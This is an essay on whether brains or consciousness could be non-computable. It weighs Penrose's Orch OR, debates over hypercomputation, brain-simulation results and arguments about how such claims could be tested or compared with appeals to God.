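Maudlin points out that some program would output everything a person says in a lifetime. The same is true of any finite record, including one of every signal that every neuron sends in a year, because the program can be a lookup table that lists what happened at each moment. No such record can therefore prove that a brain is non-computable. Davis concludes more generally in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation* that no finite amount of data is enough to tell a computable sequence from a non-computable one.

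Simulating a brain successfully for a year would not prove that the brain is computable either, because any finite record is the beginning of some infinite sequences that a program can print and others that no program can print.

A lookup table is a poor explanation because it predicts nothing beyond the data it contains. Scientists would abandon it for any law that predicted new data. The finite-data argument therefore shows that nobody could prove non-computability from behaviour alone, but evidence might still support it.

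### A box that claims to solve the halting problem

In 1958 Davis asked how anyone could rule out one day receiving a device, perhaps from extraterrestrial visitors, that computes a non-computable function. *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil, 2007) considers how to test such a device without opening it. Suppose the device is a box that takes the text of any program and prints "halts" or "never halts".

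If the answer is "halts", running the program for long enough will confirm it, but confirming "never halts" takes a proof. Such proofs are easy for some programs, but any sound program that searches for them must miss at least one program that never halts, as in Penrose's halting version of Gödel's argument.

Checking a "halts" answer can also take too long. The Busy Beaver numbers, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, show how long a machine can run before it halts. For each number of internal states, the table gives the longest run among two-symbol Turing machines that start on a blank tape and eventually halt.

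| Internal states | Longest run before halting (steps) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | more than 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on, with fifteen 10s |

These numbers make some "never halts" answers easy to check. A five-state machine that is still running after 47,176,870 steps will run forever, and a laptop can run that many steps in about a second. This method won't work for six-state machines, because no computer could run long enough.

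Proofs can settle cases that waiting cannot, but they can be hard to find, and some cases cannot be proved from the standard axioms of set theory. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the record-holding five-state machine in 1989, but it took until 2024 for an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, to prove that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting. Stefan O'Rear has built a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms and halts if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but by the second incompleteness theorem this cannot be proved from the axioms themselves. Anyone who wanted to confirm the box's answer for O'Rear's machine would have to trust stronger axioms.

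A tester can sometimes check answers to questions that are too hard for the tester to solve. Leitsch and colleagues give the example of asking a box whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from the labels on their points. If the box prints "different", the tester secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks the box which network was picked. If the two networks are the same, the box can do no better than chance, and it has less than one chance in a million of being right twenty times in a row. Similar methods work for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. But all those problems are computable, and no such method lets a tester with a single box confirm "never halts" in general.

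Leitsch and colleagues also suggest testing the box on programs whose behaviour people have already proved. One wrong answer would refute the claim that the box is always right. If the box answered every question correctly and took no longer when the proofs were difficult, that would suggest it was not searching for proofs. But a box with stored answers would be just as quick, so the best test uses questions that nobody could answer when the box arrived.

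For example, by 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge had used ordinary computers to sort all the five-state Turing machines by whether they halt. A box that had done this correctly in 1990 would have been impressive, but its success would have shown only that it had better methods than mathematicians had then. It would not have shown that no program could match it.

### Davis and Copeland on hypercomputation

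Copeland introduced the word "hypercomputation" for computing what no Turing machine can, and Davis became the best-known critic of research on it. They disagree less than their tone suggests. In *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation* (2004), a message to a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, Davis accepted that some unknown physical process might make hypercomputation possible, but he doubted it for two reasons. Turing's model seems to cover every device that people could build under current physics, so the burden of proof lies heavily on those who claim otherwise. It would also be very hard to verify an alleged hypercomputer, because people can observe only finitely many of its outputs.

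The philosopher Toby Ord replied that the point about outputs would apply equally to ordinary computers. People see only finitely many outputs from an ordinary computer, yet they reasonably believe that it computes the function it is supposed to compute. In his own message under the same title (2004), Ord attributed the difficulty instead to the fact that nobody could trace a hypercomputer's steps by hand. By contrast, an engineer can examine a pocket calculator's circuit and see why every sum that fits on the display will come out right.

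Ord's diagnosis is better. It suggests that physicists would have a reason to trust answers they could not check if they understood how the box worked and had tested the law it relies on in other systems. But they would need more confidence in that law than they need in the laws behind a calculator, which still works if its voltages are slightly off. Most proposed hypercomputers work only if some law holds exactly, at unlimited precision or over unlimited time, so a deviation too small for any experiment to detect could make the box's answers wrong.

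The philosopher Neil Tennant suggested in *Davis's reply to Ord re hypercomputation* (2004) that if nobody could ever know that a device is a hypercomputer, there is no fact of the matter about whether it is one. Penrose's claim would then be neither true nor false, rather than just hard to test. But saying that a device always answers the halting problem correctly just means that each of its answers is right, and most people think that a given program either halts or doesn't, whether or not anyone can prove it. Davis, however, agreed with Ord that the difficulty of identifying a hypercomputer counts only against its usefulness, not its existence.

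Copeland regards this as an open question for physics, and has written that it would be astonishing if nature never went beyond what Turing machines can compute. Non-computable functions do far outnumber computable ones, but the laws of nature are not a random sample of functions, and the established laws have so far turned out to be computable. Davis therefore has the stronger case on the burden of proof. He was more tentative about the mind. In *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, he wrote that brains surely execute algorithms and that whether they do anything else "remains unknown", although simplicity favours the view that they do not.

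### What an endless investigation could find out

The philosopher Kevin Kelly thinks that people exaggerate the difference between uncomputable questions and ordinary scientific ones. Carnegie Mellon University's *Computational Epistemology* explains his approach by comparing the claim that a computation will never halt with David Hume's example of whether bread will always nourish people. One bad loaf would refute the claim about bread, but no number of good loaves can verify it. Similarly, the claim about the computation would be false if it halted, but we can't verify the claim just by watching the computation run, however long we wait.

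Scientists deal with this by accepting conclusions they might later have to withdraw. Kelly (2003), in *Uncomputability*, recommends doing the same for uncomputable questions. Kugel's trial-and-error machine handles the halting problem this way: it first answers "no", then changes its answer to "yes" if the program halts.

Kelly and Oliver Schulte made these standards of success exact in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions* (1995). They imagine a method that reads an endless sequence of observations and keeps giving a verdict on a theory.

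- The method refutes the theory with certainty if it eventually rejects the theory whenever the theory is false, and never rejects it when it is true.
- It verifies the theory with certainty if it eventually accepts the theory whenever the theory is true, and never accepts it when it is false.
- It decides the theory in the limit if its verdict eventually stops changing and is then correct. Nobody needs to know when this has happened.

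Kelly and Schulte proved that a computer can test some theories whose predictions no program can work out. For example, suppose the halting box is changed to print the exact step at which a program halts, or "never" if it doesn't halt. The theory that the box is always right fixes every answer in advance, but no program can work out all of them. A computer can still find any wrong answer eventually by running all the programs a little at a time, as Marchal's dovetailer does, and comparing them with the box's answers. The theory is false if a program halts when the box printed "never", or if it doesn't halt at exactly the step the box printed.

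A theory of the brain could be testable in the same way. Suppose Penrose proposed a law under which a certain arrangement of microtubules encodes a program, and the quantum state collapses one way if the program halts and another way if it never does. Experimenters could test the law by encoding five-state Turing machines, whose behaviour is now known. One clear failure would refute it. If thousands of cases came out right, physicists would have the same kind of reason to believe it as they have for other laws, which also cover endless untested cases. A computable law could make the same predictions for every five-state machine but differ on larger ones, so people would still have to judge which law was more likely.

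*Will AI Succeed?*, a draft chapter for a debate book, says that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is not computable. Even if a function is proven non-computable, experiments are needed to find out whether a brain follows a law that involves it. Penrose has not published such a law, so there is not yet one to test.

### Failures that refute only one program

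The claim that some program can emulate the brain has a similar weakness. When a simulation fails, a believer can blame that program and suggest adding more detail. There are infinitely many programs to try, so no finite list of failures can refute the claim.

No finite record of a sequence can show whether some program prints the whole sequence, since every finite record can continue in a computable or a non-computable way. Schulte and Juhl (1996), in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*, discuss the hypothesis that there are only finitely many kinds of elementary particle, which has the same problem. However many kinds physicists have discovered, the latest might be the last, or discoveries might continue forever, so no finite set of observations can verify or refute the hypothesis.

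An investigator who uses only computable methods could not solve the problem even by observing forever. Suppose a program W reads a sequence one item at a time and prints "computable" or "not computable" after each. W should settle permanently on "computable" if and only if some program prints the sequence. Every such W fails on some sequence, which can be constructed as follows.

1. Start with any finite record. It could continue in a non-computable way, and on that continuation W would have to print "not computable" again at some point.
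2. Search through all the possible continuations until one makes W print "not computable", and add it to the record.
3. Repeat this forever.

The construction is a program, so the sequence it produces is computable. But W prints "not computable" infinitely often while reading that sequence, so W never settles on the right answer.

This proof requires a method that works for every possible sequence, which is more than scientists usually ask for. *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* expresses doubt that computability should matter as much as probability in testing hypotheses. In practice, scientists compare how well rival theories predict new results. If increasingly detailed simulations kept failing at the same point, such as when a microtubule's state collapses, that would be evidence for Penrose's view, even though another program might still succeed. If adding ordinary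 chemistry steadily improved the simulations, that would be evidence against it.

Some more specific claims on each side can be tested and shown to be false. Orch OR specifies which proteins are involved and how long a collapse should take, so it can be tested, although none of the tests so far concerns non-computability. A supporter of C could also predict that a model based on ordinary chemistry will misestimate the probability of a particular neuron firing by a stated amount. On the other side, Marchal derives from mechanism a logic that observations could contradict. The claim that a program can predict a brain's activity from its wiring alone has already failed in one animal.

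### What models of real brains predict

That animal is the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. An adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated individual neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded how other neurons responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals did not travel as models based on the wiring predicted. Neurons also release chemicals that spread to cells they do not touch, and experiments on worms with a mutation that disrupts this signalling helped explain the mismatch.

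A specific computational claim failed, at least partly because of ordinary chemistry. Researchers then added the missing signals to their models. A critic could call this the same kind of rescue that people accuse Penrose of, but in this case experimenters could measure the added signals separately.

More detailed models can reproduce some of the worm's behaviour. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues linked a simulation of 136 of its neurons to a simulated body and surroundings, and the virtual worm zigzagged towards an attractive target much as real worms do. They had adjusted the connection strengths to fit recordings, so the zigzag was a less demanding test than a prediction from anatomy alone would have been.

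Models of the fruit fly have made better predictions. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated more than 125,000 neurons, nearly the whole adult brain, using a map of the wiring and estimates of whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly identified neurons that respond to taste and others the fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons would make a fly extend its mouthparts, which experiments with real flies confirmed. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system. They trained the model to detect motion, and its activity then matched measurements from 26 earlier studies.

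Such simple models work surprisingly well. The neurons in Shiu's model just add up incoming signals and fire when the total passes a threshold. The model leaves out the shapes of the cells, direct electrical connections, most chemical signals that spread between cells, and changes caused by learning or hunger. It also starts with every neuron silent, unlike a living brain. It predicts which neurons take part in a few reflexes, but not what a particular fly will do over the next minute.

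Results from mammals cover only parts of the brain. In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues trained an artificial neural network on recordings from the visual cortex of several mice while the animals watched videos. The network predicted how neurons in other mice would respond, even to kinds of image absent from its training, such as moving dots. But it learned to match the neurons' responses without simulating the cells that produce them, and it does not account for all the variation in responses between repeated viewings.

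Penrose could accept all these results, because none of the models includes microtubules and their errors could include the effects of a small non-computable influence. He also argued for non-computability in human understanding, which worms and flies may lack. The results are a greater challenge to Hameroff, who suggested in 1998 that even an animal with about 300 neurons might have conscious moments of the kind Orch OR describes. The successes support the view that ordinary, computable processes explain much of what simple brains do, but none of the models comes close to fully emulating an animal.

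### Reports from systems with different insides

Even if someone detected a non-computable process in human brains, they would still have to show that it produces experience. Researchers normally learn what people experience from what they say and do, and two influential arguments hold that this evidence is not enough to test a theory about what goes on inside them.

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues published the unfolding argument, mainly against integrated information theory, which holds that a network is not conscious if its signals only travel forwards. But engineers can unfold a network with loops into one without them by making a new copy of its parts for every moment. For a run of eight ticks, the ring of two switches described earlier would become a row of eight pairs. Each pair would set the next and then play no further part, and the lamp would light at the same times as before.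 Unfolding an hour of a human brain's activity in steps of a thousandth of a second would take 3.6 million copies of every neuron.

The argument then goes as follows.

1. Scientists learn whether a system is conscious from its reports and other behaviour.
2. For any network with loops, there is a loop-free network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs over a chosen period.
3. So no experiment based on reports can show that one is conscious and the other is not.
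4. A theory that makes loops essential must therefore either admit that it is wrong about the loop-free network or make a claim that science cannot test.

Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues replied in 2020 that science need not treat reports as its only evidence. People know their own experience directly, so they can look for the physical features that go with it in their own brains and then extend the theory to other systems. This makes it reasonable to prefer some theories to others, but it does not test the extension, because the unfolded network would produce exactly the same reports of its supposed experiences as the original network.

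Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel generalised the problem in *Falsification and Consciousness* (2021). *The substitution argument*, a blog post about their paper, defines an inference as what experimenters conclude about someone's experience from a report or other behaviour. A prediction is what a theory implies about that experience, given a brain scan or similar data. A theory passes a test when the two agree.

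If we replace the person with a system that behaves identically but works differently inside, the experimenters' inference stays the same but most theories' predictions change, so prediction and inference no longer agree. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that such theories are already false. If a theory's predictions instead depend entirely on the behaviour from which experimenters draw their inferences, prediction and inference can never disagree, so no experiment can refute the theory.

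The same dilemma applies to computational theories. If consciousness requires running a particular algorithm, a giant lookup table that gives the same answers is a counterexample as soon as anyone accepts its reports of being conscious. If consciousness requires only giving the right answers, no report could contradict the theory. The dilemma also applies to Position C. No program could imitate a non-computable brain forever, but a lookup table could imitate one for as long as any experiment lasts.

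"Already false" is too strong, however, because counting the lookup table against a theory requires believing the table's reports, and the theory gives a reason not to. The argument does show that no experiment can settle which of them is right without an assumption about whose reports to trust. The blog post adds that the argument has less force against theories that claim only to explain consciousness in humans or other vertebrates. Many supporters of such theories would readily accept that a different mechanism could also produce consciousness.

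Within those limits, researchers can test theories of consciousness. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a comparison of integrated information theory with global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Supporters of both theories had agreed on the predictions beforehand. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at pictures. They did not find the lasting synchrony within the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicted, or the burst of activity at the front that workspace theory predicted when a picture disappeared. Researchers could test a non-computable process in the same way, by checking whether it stops under anaesthesia and returns when people wake. If it does, that would show that it accompanies consciousness in people, though it might be a side effect.

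### Consciousness as a cause of collapse

Another approach is to propose that consciousness has a physical effect that instruments can detect without relying on reports. Chalmers and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen developed a theory of this kind in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (2021). They revive the idea, once defended by the physicist Eugene Wigner, that consciousness makes quantum states collapse. In Orch OR, which Penrose defends, gravity instead causes the collapse, and the collapse produces the conscious moment.

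In the simplest version, consciousness can never be in a superposition, so a system about to enter a superposition of conscious and unconscious states collapses immediately. Chalmers and McQueen reject this version because of the quantum Zeno effect, in which measuring a quantum system often enough stops it from changing. For example, a brain might pass smoothly from "asleep" to "awake" if nothing collapsed its state. If its state instead collapses ten times along the way, at equal intervals, the chance that it is found asleep every time is about 78%. With a hundred collapses, the chance is about 98%. If the collapses were continuous, the brain would never wake up, but people do wake up, so the simplest version is false.

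Chalmers and McQueen therefore suggest that superpositions of conscious states can exist but are unstable. They describe the conscious states with integrated information theory and borrow equations from existing theories of random collapse. The more the superposed experiences differ, the faster the superposition collapses. Brains could then wake up, while superpositions of very different experiences would collapse too quickly for anyone to notice.

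Quantum computers could in principle test this. Experimenters would prepare a superposition of two states that differ in integrated information, and check whether it lasts as long as a similar superposition of states with equal integrated information. McQueen, Ian Durham and Markus Müller later designed a circuit for the smallest system that counts as conscious under integrated information theory. The system has two parts that control each other, much like the ring of switches. If its superposition lasted longer than a given version of the collapse theory allows, that version would be false. A defender could then propose a slower rate of collapse, but each such result would rule out more of the possible rates.

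A positive result would directly show only that integrated information affects collapse. Someone could accept this and still deny that two connected switches feel anything. The result would not support Penrose's claim about computability either, because the collapses in Chalmers and McQueen's theory are random, with probabilities that a program can calculate.

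## Whether the proposal resembles invoking God

An appeal to God can be a bad explanation in two ways. The first is to fill a gap that science can later fill. Isaac Newton thought that the planets' pulls on one another would gradually disorder the solar system until God intervened to correct it. In the 1780s Pierre-Simon Laplace used Newton's own law of gravity to show that the most worrying irregularity, in the orbits of Jupiter and Saturn, reverses itself over about nine hundred years. The second is to add God to an explanation that already works. Someone could accept Laplace's calculation but add that gravity works only because God makes it work. This would explain nothing more about the orbits, and no observation of the planets could count against it.

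Penrose's critics mostly accuse him of filling a gap. Marchal accuses his own opponents, who are different people, of making an idle addition.

### Marchal and the creationist

In the thread Rudnyi started in 2017, Marchal answered people who accept that a program could replace the brain but reject his conclusion that physics must follow from arithmetic. Some of them say the physical universe is too small to run his dovetailer, and Peter Jones said that only basic matter can make a computation conscious. Marchal compared such replies to the argument of a creationist who finally accepts the evidence for evolution but insists that God was needed to make it possible. He called this a "magic way of thinking" because it means answering a testable theory with a god or a substance that nobody can test.

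Later in the thread he compared basic matter to an "invisible horse". Someone could accept everything a mechanic says about a car's engine and still insist that an invisible horse pulls the car. He also mentioned the ether and phlogiston, which scientists once used to explain light and fire and later abandoned.

Marchal acknowledged in the thread that the charge assumes mechanism. If no program could replace the brain, matter might do something for consciousness that computation cannot, so it would not be idle. He does not object to physics, which he thinks never assumes that matter is basic. Nyman, who was defending him, agreed only in part, because he suspected that most physicists do treat physics as the bottom level of reality, often without thinking about it.

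The charge therefore does not concern non-computable processes. Marchal suggested in an aside that it still holds under most weaker forms of mechanism in which the program can consult an oracle. If so, a brain could be non-computable and basic matter would still contribute nothing to its experiences.

The comparison has a weakness, however. The creationist's God is unnecessary because natural selection already explains how species arose. For basic matter to be unnecessary too, arithmetic would have to explain what physicists now explain by assuming a physical world. Alan Grayson complained that it does not, writing in *My view of Bruno's theory* (2020) that the theory "predicts everything, so it predicts nothing". His example was the constant that sets the strength of gravity. If every computation exists, there are computations for every value of the constant, and Grayson saw no way to tell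 which value people should expect to measure. Marchal replied that mechanism leads to a single physics, but he did not derive the constant.

Marchal also challenged Grayson to explain how to predict a solar eclipse, and promised to show exactly where the prediction relies on a non-mechanist theory of mind. He presumably meant that astronomers calculate where the Moon's shadow will fall and then assume that people there will see the sky go dark. If Marchal is right, some continuations of those people's present state contain no eclipse, and astronomers would need a reason to ignore those continuations.

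A mechanist who accepts Marchal's earlier steps should take this challenge seriously. But astronomers can predict eclipses to within seconds, and nobody can yet predict one from arithmetic alone. For now, assuming a single physical world lets us make predictions that Marchal's theory can't. He could correctly reply that these predictions don't require the physical world to be fundamental, but he needs the missing probabilities before he can offer a replacement.

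Meeker gave a different defence of matter in Rudnyi's thread. He found it quite plausible that consciousness simply is a set of physical relations, since this would explain why it depends on brain chemistry and comes in degrees. Nyman answered that this describes how experiences and brain states vary together but doesn't explain why there is anyone to have the experiences. This objection is a problem for the physical account, but it doesn't make matter an unnecessary addition to a complete explanation, because on Nyman's own view the explanation is incomplete.

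### Pixie dust, wonder tissue and skyhooks

In April 1996 *Times Higher Education* printed a short debate about Orch OR. Hameroff and Penrose (1996) presented the theory in *Does consciousness emerge from quantum processes?*, and the philosopher Patricia Churchland (1996) replied under the same title. She asked whether there was hard evidence for the theory, whether anyone could test it, and whether it would clearly explain consciousness if true.

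Her answer to each was discouraging. She saw no evidence that quantum coherence occurs in microtubules, "only that it might". She expected defenders to dismiss a negative result from microtubules in a dish because they might behave differently in a living animal. She was most troubled that the theory did not help explain anything in particular, such as how people recall past events, why they hallucinate, or how the brain fills in the eye's blind spot. She wrote that "pixie dust in the synapses" would explain about as much.

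In her remark about pixie dust, Churchland was criticizing the proposal's power to explain consciousness. She did not claim that quantum effects in cells would be supernatural, and she applauded Penrose and Hameroff for their boldness. She also admitted that neuroscience has no theory of how people recall the punch line of a joke, let alone how they have experiences.

Daniel Dennett criticized the same fault with the term "wonder tissue", meaning brain matter that people credit with remarkable powers without explaining how it gets them. His term "skyhook" comes from *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), which includes a chapter on Penrose. A skyhook is an imaginary hook that hangs from nothing and lifts things into place. Dennett used the word for any mind-like power that is supposed to do design work without having arisen from simpler, mindless processes. He contrasted skyhooks with cranes,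 which stand on the ground. His cranes include sexual reproduction, which can speed up evolution and is itself a product of natural selection.

A non-computable law of physics would not have to be a skyhook. If it operated in dust as well as in brains, cells could have evolved to exploit it, just as eyes evolved to exploit light. Some of Penrose's remarks about what the law would do make the label more tempting. He told Nautilus that when a speck of dust collapses into one of two places, this might be a free choice, made by the dust or by the universe. He also said that "our consciousness is the reason the universe is here", though he then wondered whether "purpose" was the right word. Neither remark is part of the argument for Orch OR, whose truth doesn't depend on whether the universe has a purpose.

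Defenders have answered the biological criticisms in detail. Rick Grush and Churchland had pointed out that colchicine, a drug for gout, breaks down microtubules, yet patients who take it stay conscious. Penrose and Hameroff replied that Grush and Churchland had seriously misunderstood this evidence. Very little colchicine passes from the blood into the brain, so the patients' consciousness shows little about microtubules in neurons. The objection failed, but it shows how Orch OR could be tested. If a drug reached the brain and destroyed its microtubules without affecting consciousness, that would be strong evidence against Orch OR, whereas it is hard to think of a drug whose effects would be evidence against pixie dust.

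In *More neural than thou (reply to churchland)*, Hameroff also accused Churchland of a prejudice of her own, which he called "neuralism". This is the belief that activity in networks of neurons will completely explain experience, so there is no need to look elsewhere. He is right that nobody has established this. But Churchland made the weaker claim that neuroscience is the better bet, which is easier to defend.

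### Joining two mysteries

Stephen Hawking, Penrose's former collaborator, is quoted in Nautilus as saying that Penrose's argument seemed to be that consciousness and quantum gravity are both mysteries, "so they must be related". Chalmers made the same joke in 1995. His paper *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* suggested that quantum theories of consciousness appeal to people because of a "Law of Minimization of Mystery". According to Nautilus, Penrose dismissed Hawking's criticism and said their real disagreement was about quantum mechanics.

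The joke is unfair to Penrose, who looks for a gap in physics only because he thinks Gödel's theorem shows that understanding is non-computable. If that argument were sound, it would be sensible to look at the collapse of quantum states, and the case for doing so wouldn't rest on mystery.

In his 1995 review, McDermott called Penrose's quantum proposal a "nontheory" that gets its force from the supposed weakness of the computational alternative. He found no account in Penrose's book of how quantum effects would produce insight, awareness or free will, so even a small flaw in the Gödelian argument would leave the proposal with little support. A God-of-the-gaps argument has the same structure, because its evidence is someone else's failure to explain something.

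Penrose disagreed that everything depends on the logical argument. He said in 1996 that he had other strong reasons for his physical and biological proposals. He does have one for gravitational collapse, which he would want in order to solve the measurement problem even if nobody were conscious. But his only reason for holding that the outcomes of collapse are non-computable is the argument from Gödel's theorem.

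### Four tests

Churchland's questions cover most of the faults in a bad appeal to God, and Nyman's objection to needless assumptions covers another. Together they give four tests for whether the proposal resembles such an appeal.

- Independent evidence: is there a reason to believe in the thing apart from the gap it is supposed to fill?
- Mechanism: has anyone described how it produces its effect?
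- Refutation: could an observation count decisively against it?
- Rivals: does a simpler account explain the same facts?

| Proposal | Independent evidence | Mechanism | Refutation | Simpler rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| God as a gap-filler | None | None | Not possible | Often found later |
| Basic matter, given mechanism | None that it is basic | None | Only indirectly | Arithmetic, if someone finds the probabilities |
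| Orch OR | For some parts | Partial | Possible for some parts | Ordinary neuroscience, for behaviour |
| "Something non-computable is involved" | None if the Gödelian argument fails | None | Not possible | A computable brain |

The top row covers only the use of God as a substitute for a missing explanation. Many believers object to that use too. In the 1890s the Scottish evangelist Henry Drummond criticised fellow Christians who looked for gaps in science to fill with God.

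The claim that matter is basic does almost as badly. Ordinary experiments would come out the same whether particles were fundamental or followed from arithmetic, and nobody has explained how being fundamental would help matter produce experience. Marchal's logical test bears on the claim only indirectly, because a result against mechanism would remove his reason for thinking that basic matter does nothing. But the claim that matter is not basic has no independent evidence either, and he would need a working derivation of physics to supply some.

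Orch OR is specific enough for experiments to count against it, but its mechanism is incomplete. It lacks a law for the non-computable choice, and it also needs to explain why a collapse should feel like anything. In 1996 Hameroff and Penrose tried to explain this by suggesting that the raw components of experience are built into the universe. They called these components "funda-mentality" and drew on the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who thought that the universe consists of "occasions of experience". In their proposal, objective reduction selects and organises the components.

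The proposal treats experience as a basic ingredient of nature instead of explaining it. That isn't necessarily a fault, because physicists don't explain why electric charge exists either. But they can measure charge, and they have laws that describe what it does. Nobody can measure the experience in a speck of dust, so for now physicists can say little about what this ingredient does. Hameroff and Penrose conceded that their model depends on "some unproven assumptions".

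The bare claim that consciousness involves something non-computable meets none of the criteria that Orch OR at least partly meets. It doesn't involve microtubules, so findings about them can't refute it. A defender of Orch OR who loses an argument about decoherence or collapse radiation can always fall back on the bare claim, but doing so gives up the features that made Orch OR better than an appeal to magic.

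### A hypothesis that permits every outcome

Probability theory shows why being compatible with everything is a weakness in a claim. Under Bayes's rule, we revise our beliefs after an observation by multiplying each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of that observation if the hypothesis were true, then rescaling the results so they add up to 100%.

Suppose that experimenters are about to measure how long a quantum state lasts in a microtubule, and that they divide the possible results into ten ranges. Ten specific theories each give a probability of 91% to a different range and 1% to each of the other nine. A vague hypothesis that something non-computable is going on permits any result, so suppose it gives 10% to each range. Before the experiment, each specific theory has a probability of 9% and the vague hypothesis has 10%. The result falls in range 4.

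| Hypothesis | Before | Probability it gave to range 4 | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 4 | 9% | 91% | 0.0819 | 81.9% |
| Each of the other nine theories | 9% | 1% | 0.0009 | 0.9% |
| "Something non-computable" | 10% | 10% | 0.0100 | 10% |

The first result leaves the probability of the vague hypothesis unchanged, and by symmetry any other result would have done the same. If a repeat of the experiment also lands in range 4, the probability of theory 4 rises to about 98.6% and that of the vague hypothesis falls to about 1.3%. The vague hypothesis becomes less probable even though neither result contradicts it, because theory 4 made a more specific prediction that came true.

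The outcome is different if people consider only one specific theory. Suppose that theory 3 and the vague hypothesis start at 50% each, and the result again falls in range 4. This result had a probability of 1% under theory 3 and 10% under the vague hypothesis, so the vague hypothesis rises to about 91%. It still predicted nothing, and it gained only because theory 3 failed and people had left out the other nine theories. Arguments for a God of the gaps often work like this. So does the inference from "present computational models fail" to "something non-computable is involved", which usually leaves out a better computational model.

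The example also applies to the opposing claim that some program can emulate the brain. Almost any finite set of results is compatible with that claim, so such results give it little support, though they can strongly support specific models of the brain.

### Simplicity and the alien box

A critic might hope to rule out non-computable processes on grounds of simplicity alone. In the 1960s, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed an exact definition of simplicity that seems to do this. In his scheme, the hypotheses are all the programs that could have printed the data so far, and a program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Suppose the data are 100 binary digits that alternate between 0 and 1. A program that prints alternating digits might be 30 bits long, while one that stores the 100 digits might be 120 bits long. The shorter program gets 2⁹⁰ (about 10²⁷) times as much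 weight, so someone who reasons this way will confidently expect the digits to keep alternating.

Every hypothesis in the scheme is a program, so the hypothesis that a process is non-computable gets zero weight, which no evidence can raise. Wei Dai, the computer engineer who founded the Everything List, thought this was a mistake. If aliens arrived with a box that they said solved the halting problem, a sensible person would start to take their claim seriously after enough successful tests, but someone who used Solomonoff's prior never would.

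This person would be permanently wrong about the box but would still almost always predict its next answer correctly. Suppose the box works through a numbered list of programs and reports whether each one halts. An ordinary program can reproduce the first million answers if it is given the number of those programs that halt, which takes about 20 bits to store. It runs all million side by side until that many have halted, and the rest never will. This could take vastly longer than the age of the universe, but Solomonoff's weights don't depend on running time. The limit on the number of wrong predictions therefore rises by only about one each time the number of answers doubles.

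Dai's example shows that simplicity can't be defined as computability without assuming what is in dispute. One could widen the scheme to include programs that consult a halting oracle. The box would then have a description of fixed length, while an ordinary program that imitates it would need about one more bit each time the number of answers doubled. Each extra bit halves the imitator's weight, so the odds in favour of a real oracle would grow roughly in proportion to the number of right answers. But the wider scheme would give no weight to a box with a stronger oracle, and each further widening would leave out a still stronger one. Dai raised the possibility that no formal rule can cover everything people might reasonably come to believe.

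So Penrose's critics cannot use Solomonoff's prior as evidence against him, but they can still ask for a reason to add an oracle. Even in a wider scheme that allows oracles, a hypothesis with an oracle becomes more probable than ordinary programs only if those programs must keep getting longer to fit the data. Nobody has recorded data of that kind from a brain.

### Vital forces, capillaries and neutrinos

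Scientists have often proposed things that nobody could detect at the time. Some turned out to exist, so a proposal is not magical just because it involves something undetected.

The biologist Hans Driesch had an experimental reason to believe in a vital force. In 1891 he separated the cells of a two-cell sea urchin embryo and found that each grew into a complete, though smaller, larva. No machine he knew of could be cut in half and leave two whole machines. He concluded that development depends on a non-mechanical factor, which he called entelechy. Entelechy had no measurable size and obeyed no stated law, so it did not help anyone predict the result of the next experiment. Biologists later found that each cell carries a full set of genetic instructions and responds to signals from its neighbours, which explained his result without entelechy.

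Driesch's argument closely resembles Penrose's. Both men begin with a real ability, argue that no machine could have it, and propose that living things contain something no machine has. Driesch went wrong because he judged all possible machines by the ones he knew. Penrose tried to avoid this mistake by using a theorem about every program, but the theorem applies to people only if they can know that their own reasoning is sound.

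The neutrino is the best precedent for a defender of the proposal. In one type of radioactive decay, an atomic nucleus emits an electron. Physicists expected these electrons all to have the same energy, but experiments found a continuous range up to a fixed maximum. Niels Bohr was willing to consider that energy might not always be conserved. In December 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, carries off the missing energy. It had to be electrically neutral and very light, and he worried that nobody would ever detect it.

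Pauli was filling a gap, but he specified the size of the gap in each decay and the properties the particle had to have. By 1934 Enrico Fermi had developed a theory of the process that predicted how many electrons would have each energy. In the same year Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls estimated how often neutrinos would interact with matter, and thought detecting them was practically impossible. Nuclear reactors later provided a powerful enough source. In 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines reported pairs of flashes, a few millionths of a second apart, from particles that a neutrino produces when it strikes a proton.

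Physicists detected the neutrino 26 years after Pauli suggested it. Penrose's proposal has gone unconfirmed for longer, but that does not refute it. The more important difference is that physicists had a quantitative theory of the neutrino within four years of Pauli's suggestion, while nobody has written down the non-computable law that Penrose needs.

Penrose prefers a comparison with William Harvey, quoted in *Dualism (3)*, a web page on theories of the quantum mind. In 1628 Harvey argued that blood circulates, and inferred that it must get from the arteries to the veins through passages too small to see. Marcello Malpighi saw them through a microscope in 1661. Penrose said he still hoped to find a structure that preserves quantum coherence in the brain, because he thinks it "ought to be there".

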